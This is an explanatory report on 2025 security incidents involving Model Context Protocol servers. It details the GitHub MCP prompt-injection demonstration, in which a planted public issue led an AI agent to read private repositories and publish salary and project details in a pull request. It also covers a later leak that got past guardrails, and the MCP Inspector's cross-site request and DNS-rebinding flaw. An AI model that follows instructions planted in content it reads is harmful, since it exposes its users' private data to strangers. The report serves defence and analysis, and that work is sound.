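# Malicious and vulnerable Model Context Protocol servers discovered in 2025

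## How MCP servers work and how people installed them in early 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications call outside programs to read data and take actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, each new data source had previously needed its own custom connection, and MCP would replace these with a common standard. Anthropic released ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems the same day.

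An MCP server is a program that offers tools over MCP, and an MCP client is the AI application that connects to it. In the protocol's first months, a server was usually a small program running on the user's own computer rather than on a remote machine.

During 2025, security researchers disclosed four cases in which MCP software put users' data or machines at risk. Only one involved a program that someone had deliberately written to cause harm. Each failure depended on what the server could do, how much of it the user could see, and how its code got onto the machine.

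### One request from start to finish

*Tools* (2024), a page of the Model Context Protocol's launch specification, uses a weather lookup as its worked example. When the client connects, it requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name (here `get_weather`), a description in ordinary English, and a formal definition of the arguments the tool takes, in this case a location. The client passes all this to the model, so the model receives text written by the server's author before it starts on the user's question.

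When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model reads the question alongside the tool descriptions, picks `get_weather`, and produces a tool call containing the tool's name and the argument "New York". The client sends the call to the server as a short structured message. The server runs the function, which might query a weather service, and returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The client adds that line to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

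The user sees little of this. In Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Mac and Windows, the user can open a list of available tools, gets a box asking to approve an action before it happens, and reads the answer at the end. The protocol's designers recommended such boxes from the start. They wanted a person to be able to refuse any call, and they wanted clients to show a call's inputs beforehand so that private data would not leave by malice or accident. But these are recommendations ("SHOULD" in technical standards) rather than requirements ("MUST"), so a client without an approval box still conforms. A 2026 draft from the Model Context Protocol project keeps the same wording.

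MCP specifies the format of messages but places no technical limit on what the server's code does between receiving a call and returning a result. A weather server could look up the temperature, also send the user's location to an address chosen by the server's author, and still return the same line about New York. The client, the model and the user would see no sign of this. The user approved only a tool name and an argument, and trusted the server with the rest.

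The text that a tool returns is a second weak point, because a language model cannot reliably tell information from instructions when both reach it as text. If a tool fetches a web page or a comment that a stranger wrote, that text enters the model's input along with the user's. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that a model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. A client can connect to several servers at once, so an instruction in one server's result may lead the model to call a tool on another. The launch specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but does not specify a method.

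### Local servers

A local server runs as a process on the user's machine. The client starts it and exchanges text with it over standard input and output, the two channels every command-line program has. The specification therefore calls this method the stdio transport.

To install a local server in Claude Desktop, the user opened a configuration file and typed in the command that starts it. The developer Simon Willison (2024), in *25th November 2024*, his blog entry for launch day, found the procedure "pretty clunky" and noted that there was as yet no other way to try MCP. The official install guide from the Model Context Protocol project takes a server for handling files as its example. Cut down to a single folder, its command is:

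`npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/username/Desktop`

The command `npx` fetches a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it. The `-y` flag skips the installation prompt, the long name identifies the package, and the path at the end specifies a folder that the server may use. After the user saves the file and restarts Claude Desktop, the application starts the server at every launch.

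The guide warns that the server has the permissions of the user's account and can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. Only the server's own code enforces the folder limit set in the command, so a server written to ignore it could read the rest of the user's documents. Approval boxes don't prevent this, because they cover only tool calls, and the server starts running when the application opens.

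Many servers also need a key, a secret string that an online service accepts in place of a login. According to the Model Context Protocol project's debugging guide, a local server inherits only a few settings from the user's environment, and the user can supply others, such as keys, in the configuration file. That file is plain text, and local servers normally all run under the same user account, so a malicious server could read the other servers' keys from it.

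### Remote servers

A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the client connects to it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The login follows OAuth, the scheme that lets people sign in to a website with an account they hold elsewhere. Under the rules the Model Context Protocol (2025) project published in March 2025, a server that requires a login refuses the client's first request. The client then opens a web browser for the user to log in, and receives an access token, a string that identifies the user and lets the client act on their behalf. If the server works with another company's service, it can also obtain and hold a token for that service. The rules made all of this optional, so an operator could also run a server that accepted anyone.

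A remote server runs with the operator's privileges, on a machine the user cannot inspect, and has no direct access to the user's files. It can reach whatever the user's token gives access to, such as a mailbox or a private code repository. The operator chooses which version runs and can change it at any time.

In early 2025 many clients, including Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, could connect only to local servers. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), from the security company JFrog, describes how a small program named mcp-remote let them use remote servers too. The client starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote relays messages between the client and the remote server. Users were therefore running a program with their own full permissions that exchanged messages with somebody else's machine.

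The protocol's maintainers have since replaced the original HTTP transport, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a stateless design in which every request carries its own version and capabilities. All four cases date from before the stateless design.

### npm packages and the unpinned line

Anyone with an npm account can publish a package, according to npm's *About public packages*. Opening an account requires a username, an email address and a password, and the command `npm publish` uploads the package. A scoped package name, such as `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem`, begins with the name of the user or organisation that owns it. An unscoped name, such as `mcp-remote`, does not identify an owner, so a company's name inside one does not prove that the company published the package.

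Publishers release updates the same way, by uploading the package under a new version number, and npm makes the new version available to everyone. npm emails the account holder about each release but does not notify the people who run the package.

npx looks for the package on the user's machine and, if it is missing, downloads and runs it. It normally asks for confirmation before downloading because people mistype package names, and a mistyped name may belong to somebody else's package, according to npm's manual page *npx*. The `-y` in the install guide's command skips this confirmation.

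Users can pin a package by adding a version number to its name, as in `package@1.2.3`, so that npx runs only that release. The command in the official install guide has no version number, and neither does JFrog's sample configuration for mcp-remote. People who copied such lines were requesting whichever release npm offered.

Suppose a user reads the code of version 1.0.15 of a package, which most users will not have done, finds it harmless, and adds the unpinned line to the configuration. The publisher later uploads 1.0.16 with an extra line of code. On a new computer, or after the user clears npm's cache of downloaded packages, the unchanged configuration fetches 1.0.16 and runs it with the user's permissions and keys, even though nobody on the user's side has read that release.

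How soon an existing installation picked up a new release is less certain. In October 2024, the npm user jeff-an reported in *npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match* (2024) that, on some machines only, npx kept running an old stored copy even when a newer release fit the version range in the command. npm's *Releases* lists a fix dated 5 March 2025 that makes npx update the stored copy where it can. Both the report and the fix concern version ranges, and npx may have behaved differently when the command gave only a package name. Either way, two people using the same unpinned command could be running different code.

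Pinning an npx line to one version keeps a faulty release in place even after the maker has repaired it, until the user edits the version number. It also locks only the package named in the line, so the packages it depends on may still change. npm offers signed records of where a release came from (provenance attestations), and public registries of MCP servers have since appeared, but an npx line runs without checking either.

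### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Two of the four cases have a CVE number. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier made of a year and a serial number, so that software makers, researchers and scanning tools can use the same name for it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical.

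The score comes from a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the software over a network, whether the attacker needs an account on it, whether the victim has to do something first, and how much the attacker can then read, alter or shut down. JFrog gives the flaw in mcp-remote a score of 9.6 because an attacker can exploit it over a network without an account and the damage is high on every count, though the user has to make a connection first. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), a post for the security company Oligo, gives the flaw in the MCP Inspector a score of 9.4. Both flaws allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run commands of their choice on someone else's machine.

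A high score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much harm it would do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried one out. The CVE catalogue records flaws, so a package that does exactly what its malicious author intended will often have no CVE number. A scanner that checks installed software against the catalogue may therefore not flag it.

### Three kinds of failure

**A malicious server** contains code that its author wrote to harm the people who run it. This is a supply-chain attack because the harm comes through software the victims chose to install. One example is the npm package postmark-mcp, which secretly copied its users' emails.

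**Vulnerable software** is the more familiar problem. Its maker means well, but a mistake lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. Both mcp-remote and the MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, had flaws of this kind.

**Sound software can be misused through the content it reads**, even when its author is honest and it has no bug that a new release could repair. The server works as designed, and the harm comes from text that an outsider has put where the model will read it. GitHub's official MCP server was open to this kind of misuse through prompt injection.

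An attack can combine a vulnerable program with a malicious server. The flaw in mcp-remote was an honest mistake, and it could do damage only if the program connected to a server that an attacker ran or had hijacked, or if an attacker on the local network tampered with an unencrypted connection.

### Warnings before May 2025

The launch specification advised showing users the inputs of a call as a precaution against leaks. By April 2025 Pynt, a company that sells security testing, had built an example of such a leak. Pynt's *Demystifying MCP (Model Context Protocol)* describes connecting Claude Desktop to a deliberately malicious server, to which Claude submits sensitive transaction data during the conversation. Pynt advised treating an MCP server as executable code with its own privileges, whereas many developers apparently thought of it as just a source of data.

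That advice was good, though the evidence behind it was a staged conversation with a server built for the purpose. In July 2025, JFrog likewise described the earlier research as demonstrations of what could happen when a client connects to a malicious server. Such demonstrations established that the attack routes existed, but not how many users would install a malicious server or whether attackers would bother to write one.

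## Prompt injection through GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which store a project's files and a record of every change. Only people the owner approves can see a private repository, but anyone can read a public one. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally also post an issue, which is a short text that reports a bug or requests a feature, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an AI application list repositories, read files and issues, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that the owner can accept or reject.

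On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could turn these abilities against the developer who had installed the server. In the attack, described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker posts an issue and waits for the developer's AI agent (an AI application that carries out tasks through a series of tool calls) to read it. The attack requires no stolen password or malicious software.

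### The demonstration

The researchers used a demonstration account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and sensitive information about the user. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's server. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, later reconstructed the sequence of tool calls. In outline, the attack ran like this:

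1. An outsider posts an issue in the Pacman repository. In ordinary English, it requests an addition to the README (the project's front-page description) about the author and the author's other work.
2. The user types "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!", a request whose wording the AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) preserves.
3. The model calls `list_issues`, and the server returns the text of the open issues, with the planted one among them.
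4. The model follows the planted text. It lists every repository the account can reach and reads their README files, private ones included.
5. The model writes what it has found into a new version of the Pacman README and opens a pull request in the public repository.

The pull request exposed the user's salary, their plan to move to South America, and the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star. The user did not have to accept the change for the leak to happen. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, a pull request in a public repository is visible to everyone as soon as it exists.

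This was a demonstration, and Invariant reported no victims. Its researchers wrote the issue, owned the repositories and typed the request themselves. The AI Incident Database entry reprints Invariant's post, so it is not evidence of a separate attack. The researchers showed that the attack worked from end to end with an ordinary client and a leading model of the time. An attacker would still have needed a developer who kept secrets in private repositories, had given the server access to them, and sent an agent to read a public issue list, none of which seems unusual for a working programmer.

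### Why GitHub could not fix it alone

Invariant calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, in which a prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls even though every tool is trustworthy. The tools in this case were GitHub's own and worked as designed, whereas earlier MCP research had focused on tool poisoning, in which the tools themselves are compromised.

Invariant's post describes a "critical vulnerability" affecting the server, then states that the server's code is not at fault. The second statement is more accurate, because the server does not receive the user's original request, and a tool call does not show whether the user or a stranger's issue prompted it. A developer might ask an agent to copy a paragraph from a private project into a public README, which would produce calls that look the same as those in the demonstration. A patch that blocked such calls would therefore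 also block the developer's legitimate request.

The client is better placed because it holds the whole conversation, including the results of earlier calls. Invariant therefore argued that the fix had to involve the whole agent system, and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page by the maker of a logging tool for agents, reports that the case received no CVE number and that some practitioners saw it as a known kind of prompt injection combined with an overly broad access token. That describes the mechanism fairly. By that account, the remedy lies outside the server's code, in the token the user supplies and the client that acts on the GitHub issue.

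GitHub could still limit what the server passes on, and it has since done so in several ways. But these limits also make the server less useful, and GitHub has left the strongest ones for users to turn on.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison gave the best-known explanation of the case the same day, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his note on the research. He described it as an instance of the "lethal trifecta", his name for three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. He had previously worried about users connecting several MCP servers that each supplied one of the three, but GitHub's server supplied all three by itself.

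The idea can be tested on the demonstration by taking away one ability at a time.

**Without access to private data**, the agent still reads the planted issue and may follow its instructions. It lists only public repositories and finds only public README files, so the pull request contains only information the attacker could have looked up. The trifecta tests only for leaks, so an attacker can still use an agent that passes it to waste the owner's time with a silly pull request or try to slip bad code into the public project.

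If the agent instead keeps its access but **never sees a stranger's text**, the planted issue doesn't reach the model and the attack does not start. This is hard to arrange because comments and pull requests also contain text from outsiders, and a public project's files may too. It would also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked, since most of the value of a public issue list lies in reports from people the owner has never met.

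**With no way to send information out**, the agent still reads the issue and collects the private details, and the user might see an odd summary in the chat window, but the attacker gets nothing. This holds only if every outward channel is closed, including those on other servers connected to the same client. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds a less obvious channel, a link to an outside address, which can carry data out when the client displays it automatically. In the demonstration, the agent would also have been unable to propose any fix for the issues, which was the purpose of the request.

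Removing any one of the three abilities would have stopped this leak, though the user would lose something different in each case. Willison wrote that he did not know the best fix, and advised people to be very careful with any setup that combined all three.

### Approval boxes and "Always Allow"

A user who read every approval box in Claude Desktop could have stopped the attack. The last box would have been the clearest warning, because the text to be posted to a public repository included a salary. Refusing that call alone would have been enough, since the earlier calls had not made any private data public.

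Invariant thought many users had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching, though it gave no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* explains why people might do so even when they know the risk. A confirmation protects users only if they check the details of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls. In the demonstration, before anything went wrong, an account with ten repositories would have produced about a dozen confirmation boxes, most of which would have looked like routine reading: one for the issues, one for the list of repositories and one for each README.

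Approving each tool call takes up the user's attention, which the agent was supposed to save. Microsoft makes the same complaint about approval in general, that it scales badly and makes users less vigilant. Where the client allows it, a reasonable compromise is to approve tools that read in advance and require confirmation only for tools that publish. The user then sees the confirmation box containing the dangerous text without first going through a dozen harmless ones. This still depends on the user reading a long pull request carefully, even when busy.

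A list of approved tools would have helped even less. Herkos notes that the user had legitimately allowed every tool the attack used, so a filter that checks only tool names would have let all of it through.

### Narrower tokens and the one-repository rule

If the user's access token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the requests to read private repositories, regardless of the model's output or how closely the user was watching. This is the easiest to trust of the defences available in May 2025, because it doesn't rely on recognising an attack. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens for this purpose and enforces their permissions at its API rather than in the agent.

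Limiting each token to one project is inconvenient for developers, who need a separate token for each project or have to change the configuration when they switch. The agent also can't do work that spans projects, such as carrying a fix from a private library into a public program. Invariant recommended limiting access but objected that token permissions are often too rigid, so it proposed rules that a separate program enforces while the agent works. Invariant sold such a program, Guardrails, and so had a commercial reason to find tokens inadequate, but its objection is sound.

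Its example rule allows one repository per session. The program blocks any call whose repository or owner differs from that of earlier calls in the session. An agent that has listed Pacman's issues can then read Pacman's files and open a Pacman pull request, but a call to read Jupiter Star fails. The user can work on Jupiter Star in a separate session with the same token, but no single session can include work across projects.

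The rule may have a gap because it compares the repositories named in different calls, and some calls name none. For instance, the server's tool for searching repositories takes only a search phrase. Unless the rule treats such calls separately, an agent could collect the names of private repositories and publish them in Pacman without opening any of them. The demonstration leaked names, among other things, and the name of an unannounced product can be sensitive.

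### Tracking where information came from

A more ambitious defence, called information-flow control, attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent works, and checks them before each action. The model plays no part in this check, so an injection that manipulates the model does not change the result.

Ntousakis built a version called SAMOS. It runs at a gateway, a program that every call between the client and its MCP servers must pass through. A developer or administrator labels each tool "high" or "low" twice, once for the confidentiality of what it reads and once for where it writes. The gateway keeps a running label for the session. In the thesis's account of the GitHub attack, `list_issues` reads from a public repository, so the session becomes "low". When the planted issue leads the model to request a private file, the gateway blocks the request because the file is "high" and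 the session is "low".

The tool `get_file_contents` reads both public and private files, so a fixed label on it cannot be right every time. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report whether the repository it has read is public or private, or splitting it into a public and a private version. Both require changes to the server, which makes the gateway somewhat less appealing because it was meant to be added from outside the server.

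The thesis supports SAMOS with only this case and does not measure how often the gateway would block legitimate work. The gateway would probably do so regularly. For example, a maintainer might reasonably ask an agent to compare a public bug report with private test results, but SAMOS would refuse at the first private file, before anything had left the account. Ntousakis suggests handing such work to a second agent in its own session. He also acknowledges that people must write the labels by hand and that two levels are coarse.

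Both SAMOS and Invariant's rule depend on identifying which calls belong to the same session. MCP's newer stateless design has no protocol sessions, as GitHub (2026) told its users in July. The client still has a conversation with a beginning and an end, but a gateway that relied on the protocol to identify sessions will need another way to do it.

Microsoft has described a design that intervenes later and therefore less often. It labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. After the agent has read the public issue and a private file, its context is labeled both untrusted and private. The agent can continue to read and reason, but if it tries to post to a public place, the system either blocks the action or asks the user. Work that involves only public repositories, or only private ones, runs without interruption. The maintainer with the private test results would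 get an answer in the chat window and see a prompt only when trying to publish it.

Microsoft worked with GitHub to put such labels into GitHub's MCP server. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, the reference site for Go packages, describes how they work. Issue text is always labeled untrusted, even in a private repository. If a search returns several repositories and one is private, the whole result is labeled private, because once the items are in the agent's context they can all be copied together. That would close the gap that a one-repository rule alone may leave for repository names.

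The labels take effect only if a user requests them in the server's configuration and a client enforces them. Microsoft's example of such a client is GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, where support was experimental and covered only selected tools from GitHub's server. This arrangement fits Invariant's original argument quite closely, because GitHub supplies information that only the server has and the client decides what the agent may do with it.

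### What GitHub has changed in the server

GitHub made its first relevant change in August 2025, when it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025). If the scan finds one, the server blocks the call, though the user can usually override the block. The protection is on by default, according to GitHub's documentation. It would not have stopped the demonstration, since a salary and a travel plan do not look like access keys. GitHub warned in the announcement that the feature would not stop leaks of other data.

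In September, GitHub (2025) added a login with short-lived credentials as an alternative to personal tokens. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone steals one, but Invariant's attack didn't involve a stolen credential. The agent used the owner's access while the owner was logged in.

The changes of December 2025 addressed the problem more directly. GitHub (2025) introduced a filter, on by default, that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before they reach the model. Attackers can hide instructions in invisible characters or in parts of a page that GitHub doesn't display, so a person checking the issue would see nothing wrong. The filter is useful, but it would not remove the instructions in the planted Pacman issue, which were in visible English.

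The same release added lockdown mode, which users must switch on. In this mode, the server withholds the text of issues and comments in public repositories unless their author has push access, meaning permission to change the project's files directly. Someone had proposed such a filter in the server's public issue list soon after Invariant's disclosure, and DevClass called the proposal "an interesting but crude solution" because it would discard many useful contributions.

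That judgement has held up. GitHub's guide to lockdown for automated workflows lists jobs for which users may want it off, including issue triage (sorting reports from all users), spam detection and issue planning. GitHub says these workflows should have other safety controls. The user in the demonstration was asking for help with public issues, so lockdown would have protected that user mainly by defeating the purpose of the request.

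It is also unclear how much lockdown mode covers. The server's June 2026 README (GitHub, 2026) lists the tools that lockdown affects, including those that read single issues, comments and reviews. The list omits `list_issues`, the tool that brought in the planted text in Ntousakis's reconstruction. The list may be incomplete, but a user who relies on lockdown would do well to test `list_issues` first.

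*Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), from the Japanese company Classmethod, describes a small test that found the opposite problem. A developer at the company tried to read two issues in someone else's repository. The server refused both, including one whose author probably had push access, because it lacked permission to check the authors' rights and returned an error. Refusing access in such cases is safe, but it means that the mode suits people who maintain a project and is of little use to those who want to read issues in other people's projects.

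Lockdown mode also had a flaw, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) records as CVE-2026-48529 with a severity of 6.0. When several people shared one server over HTTP, lockdown mode used the first user's credentials to check authors' permissions for everyone. If that user's token expired, the protection could fail completely. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2.

The server also has a read-only mode, which GitHub mentioned in December 2025. In this mode, the server gives the model no tools that can change anything on GitHub, so it no longer supplies the third part of the trifecta. An agent can still summarise the Pacman issues and suggest fixes in the chat, but the user has to make the changes, which is a minor inconvenience for someone who mostly wants to catch up on a project.

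In January 2026, GitHub made the server hide tools that a user's older-style token has no permission to use (GitHub, 2026). GitHub presented the change as a way to reduce clutter. It adds little protection against this attack, because a token with enough permissions for the demonstration would have left all the necessary tools visible.

A careful user can now prevent the 2025 attack, most simply by giving GitHub's server a token for only one repository or running it in read-only mode. A user who gives it a broad token, accepts the defaults and clicks "Always Allow" still has all three parts of the trifecta. The security of the private repositories would then depend mainly on the model not following malicious instructions in a stranger's issue.

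### How far the model itself can be trusted

In May 2025, Invariant showed that Claude 4 Opus, then a recent model that its developer had trained for safety, could be manipulated by what Invariant considered a fairly simple injection. Invariant added that many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the attack. This was one successful demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate even for Claude 4 Opus, and it doesn't show how 2026 models would behave.

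A more recent case suggests that the problem persists. In *GitLost*, a July 2026 post for Noma Security, Levi reported a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot responds automatically to events in a repository. In another demonstration by researchers, Levi's team posted an innocent-looking issue in a public repository, and the agent published the contents of a private README as a comment, although GitHub had put guardrails in place against this. The workflow had read access to the organisation's other repositories and permission to post comments, so all three parts of the trifecta were present. The researchers tested a whole product in one configuration, so the result does not show how often any particular model follows injected instructions.

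A model that resists most injections can still be compromised by repeated attempts. Levi got through after trying several different wordings, and posting an issue takes almost no effort. If a model resists 99 injections out of 100 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a maintainer would probably notice a hundred strange issues. But attackers can spread their attempts over a hundred projects and practise on their own copy of the agent before posting anything.

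Microsoft advises agent designers to assume that a prompt injection can cause anything a user's prompt could. On that assumption, a more resistant model makes successful attacks rarer, but the access token's permissions still determine how much a successful attack can reach.

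## The MCP Inspector flaw, fixed in June 2025

The MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers, had a flaw (CVE-2025-49596) that let any web page a developer opened while the Inspector was running run commands on their computer. This more conventional flaw involved no model, unlike the attack on GitHub's server, which worked because a model followed instructions in a stranger's text. The security company Tenable reported the flaw to Anthropic in March 2025, Oligo reported it separately in April, and Anthropic fixed it on 13 June.

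### Why a testing tool can start programs

Developers usually want to try an MCP server by hand before connecting it to a model. The Inspector gives them a browser page where they can call the server's tools and see the results.

A browser page can't start programs on the computer, though, so the Inspector has a second part, a proxy that runs in the background on the same machine. When the developer enters the command that starts a local server and connects, the page sends that command to the proxy. The proxy runs it, then relays messages between the page and the new server.

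The proxy has to accept almost any command, because developers write servers in many languages and keep them anywhere on the disk. A list of allowed programs would not have helped much, since Node and Python, which run many MCP servers, can also run any other code. The proxy could be safe only if it accepted commands from the developer's own Inspector page and nowhere else.

Before version 0.14.1, the MCP Inspector's proxy accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* (2025) attributes the flaw to missing authentication and network restrictions. Tenable found it by watching the traffic between the Inspector's page and the proxy, which contained no password or other proof of who was sending it. Its researchers replaced the server's command with one that waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. An attacker could have sent a command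 that copies files or opens a remote connection. That command would have run with the developer's permissions, which normally include access to the keys in an MCP client's configuration file.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, lists releases from 0.0.1 to 0.14.0 as affected, so the Inspector had apparently never checked who was sending commands. Some developers may also have been running it without realising. Lumelsky notes that the quickstart guide for the official Python toolkit recommended the command `mcp dev`, which starts the Inspector in the background.

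### How a web page reached the proxy

By default, the proxy accepted connections from every network the computer was connected to. Anyone on the same office or café network could send it a command directly. If the Inspector was running on a public server, anyone on the internet could do the same.

A home router or firewall usually keeps outsiders from connecting to a laptop in this way, but it doesn't stop the developer's browser, which already runs on the laptop. A script in a web page can make the browser send requests to other addresses, including 127.0.0.1, or localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. So if a developer had the Inspector running and opened an attacker's page, the page's script could send a command to the proxy, which would run it. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery because the victim's browser sends a request that a different website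 composed.

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's replies without permission. But the policy still lets many requests through, and the proxy ran the command as soon as the request arrived, whether or not the script could read the reply. According to Tenable, the proxy also gave every website permission, so the browser blocked neither the requests nor the replies.

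The attack works only if the Inspector is running when the developer visits a malicious website. Tenable describes the visit as the only prerequisite, which is slightly too strong, since a developer might run the Inspector for an hour and then close it. The attacker's best chance would probably be a page that developers read while testing a server. Lumelsky suggests a blog post with the attack hidden in it.

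#### The address 0.0.0.0

Lumelsky's demonstration sent its request to 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. The address 0.0.0.0 is a placeholder that does not belong to any particular machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections at all of its computer's addresses. When a browser tries to connect to 0.0.0.0, however, the connection can reach the user's own computer, much as if the page had requested localhost.

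A browser that restricts access to localhost may not block requests to the placeholder address 0.0.0.0. Oligo publicized this problem in 2024 as "0.0.0.0 Day" and traced it back 19 years. When Lumelsky wrote about the Inspector in June 2025, Chromium (the software Chrome is built on) and Firefox were still unpatched.

Tenable's example sends its request straight to 127.0.0.1 and doesn't use 0.0.0.0, although much of the coverage presented the attack as a chain of the browser flaw and the Inspector flaw. A browser update that blocked only 0.0.0.0 would have left the proxy reachable through 127.0.0.1, the more obvious address.

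#### DNS rebinding

The attacker could also change what a website's name refers to. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and whoever owns a name decides which address it leads to. In a DNS rebinding attack on the Inspector:

1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's site. DNS gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads the page from there.
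2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the same name now leads to 127.0.0.1 or 0.0.0.0.
3. The page's script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again and connects to the proxy on the developer's machine.
4. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the proxy as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its replies.

This gets around the same-origin policy even when a local program gives other websites no permission. But it is less dependable than a plain request, and Tenable cautions that success varies with the victim's browser and operating system.

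### What version 0.14.1 changed

The main fix was a session token, a long random string that the Inspector generates each time it starts. Every request to the proxy must now include it. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*, an analysis by a threat-intelligence company, reports that patched versions return an authentication error to any request without the token. Developers hardly notice the change because the Inspector prints a link that already contains the token. Lumelsky compares the arrangement to the one in Jupyter, a popular tool for running code in a browser page, which also needs to keep other websites out.

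Anthropic also made the proxy listen only on localhost by default. This blocks attackers on the same network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, but alone it would not have stopped the attack from a web page, because the developer's browser connects from the same machine.

The new version checks two headers that browsers attach to requests, to block attacks from web pages. The Origin header names the site whose script sent the request, and the proxy now accepts only the Inspector's own page. The Host header names the host that the browser was trying to reach. In a rebinding attack, that would be the attacker's domain instead of localhost, so the mismatch reveals the attack. These checks could not have replaced the token, because an attacker who connects with their own program can write anything in the headers.

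The Model Context Protocol project's current documentation still describes a token for each launch and gives the same reason for it, which is that the Inspector's local server can start processes on the user's machine. The Inspector now also writes the token into its own web page so that the page still works after a reload. This makes protection against rebinding more important, because an attacker who could read the page would also get the token. Developers can turn off authentication with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

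The fix does not protect someone who keeps an old copy. Lumelsky warns that a developer may have one Inspector installed for the whole machine and others inside individual projects, and that each needs its own update. An npx command pinned to 0.14.0 would also have kept running the vulnerable version.

### Whether browsers have closed the route

Google has since restricted this kind of request in Chrome. *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2025), the Chrome team's announcement, describes a permission prompt that appears when a public website tries to reach the user's own computer or local network. The team postponed the prompt from version 141 to 142, which came out in October 2025 according to Visualware (2026), a maker of connection-testing software. A website cannot exempt itself, and Chrome rejects such requests outright if the page didn't load over an encrypted connection.

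Firefox began adding a similar permission in 2026. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that it is reaching desktop users gradually with versions 151 to 153, with Android to come later. Mozilla had earlier built a block for 0.0.0.0 only, which was active in Nightly, Firefox's test edition. Users of the ordinary edition could turn it on from version 131, but Mozilla wanted to hear from users who relied on the address before applying the block to everyone.

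Safari's developers had not taken a public position on Chrome's design when Thompson wrote. Visualware's page from around April 2026 lists Safari among the browsers that did not enforce the restrictions.

The new permissions should cover 0.0.0.0, since a connection to that address ends at the user's own computer. But neither Thompson's announcement nor Mozilla's newsletter mentions the address, so they don't confirm that the route is closed. The permissions may well help more against direct requests to 127.0.0.1, which both clearly cover. Chrome's version should also hinder DNS rebinding, because it checks the IP address a name resolves to as well as the name.

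Thompson confirmed that Chrome's rule doesn't apply when the whole tab moves to a local address, as when someone opens their router's settings page. The Inspector's old proxy took its command from the web address in the request, so a malicious page might have succeeded by redirecting the tab to the proxy. Where the prompt does appear, it protects only people who refuse it, and a developer who runs local tools all day may be more likely than most to click "Allow".

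### Ninety-nine days from first contact to fix

According to the log in Tenable's advisory, Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact on 6 March 2025 because its own disclosure policy conflicted with that of HackerOne, the company through which Anthropic receives reports of flaws. On 19 March Anthropic asked Tenable to use HackerOne anyway. Tenable wanted confirmation that its own policy would apply, and Anthropic repeated its request the next day. Tenable explained the conflict further on 24 March. Anthropic then named a direct contact, and Tenable sent the details of the flaw on 26 March.

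The argument over terms therefore took 20 days, during which Anthropic could not start on a fix because it did not have the details. The log doesn't include the disputed terms and is one party's record, so it is difficult to apportion blame. But a company warned by an established security firm has an obvious interest in learning the details first and settling the terms afterwards.

The repair then took 79 days. Anthropic told Tenable on 17 April, and again on 21 May, that a fix was in progress. Lumelsky writes that Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April, with a working attack from a public website, and learned from Anthropic that another researcher had reported it on 26 March.

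The fix came 79 days after Tenable described the flaw to Anthropic, within the 90 days that many security researchers allow before they publish. That still seems long, because the proxy needed a token and a few checks, both well-established remedies, and because Oligo found the flaw independently 23 days after Tenable's report, which suggests that attackers could have found it too. Meanwhile, the documentation told users to run the Inspector only on trusted networks. That was reasonable advice against attackers on the same network, but a developer who followed it could still be attacked by opening a malicious web page.

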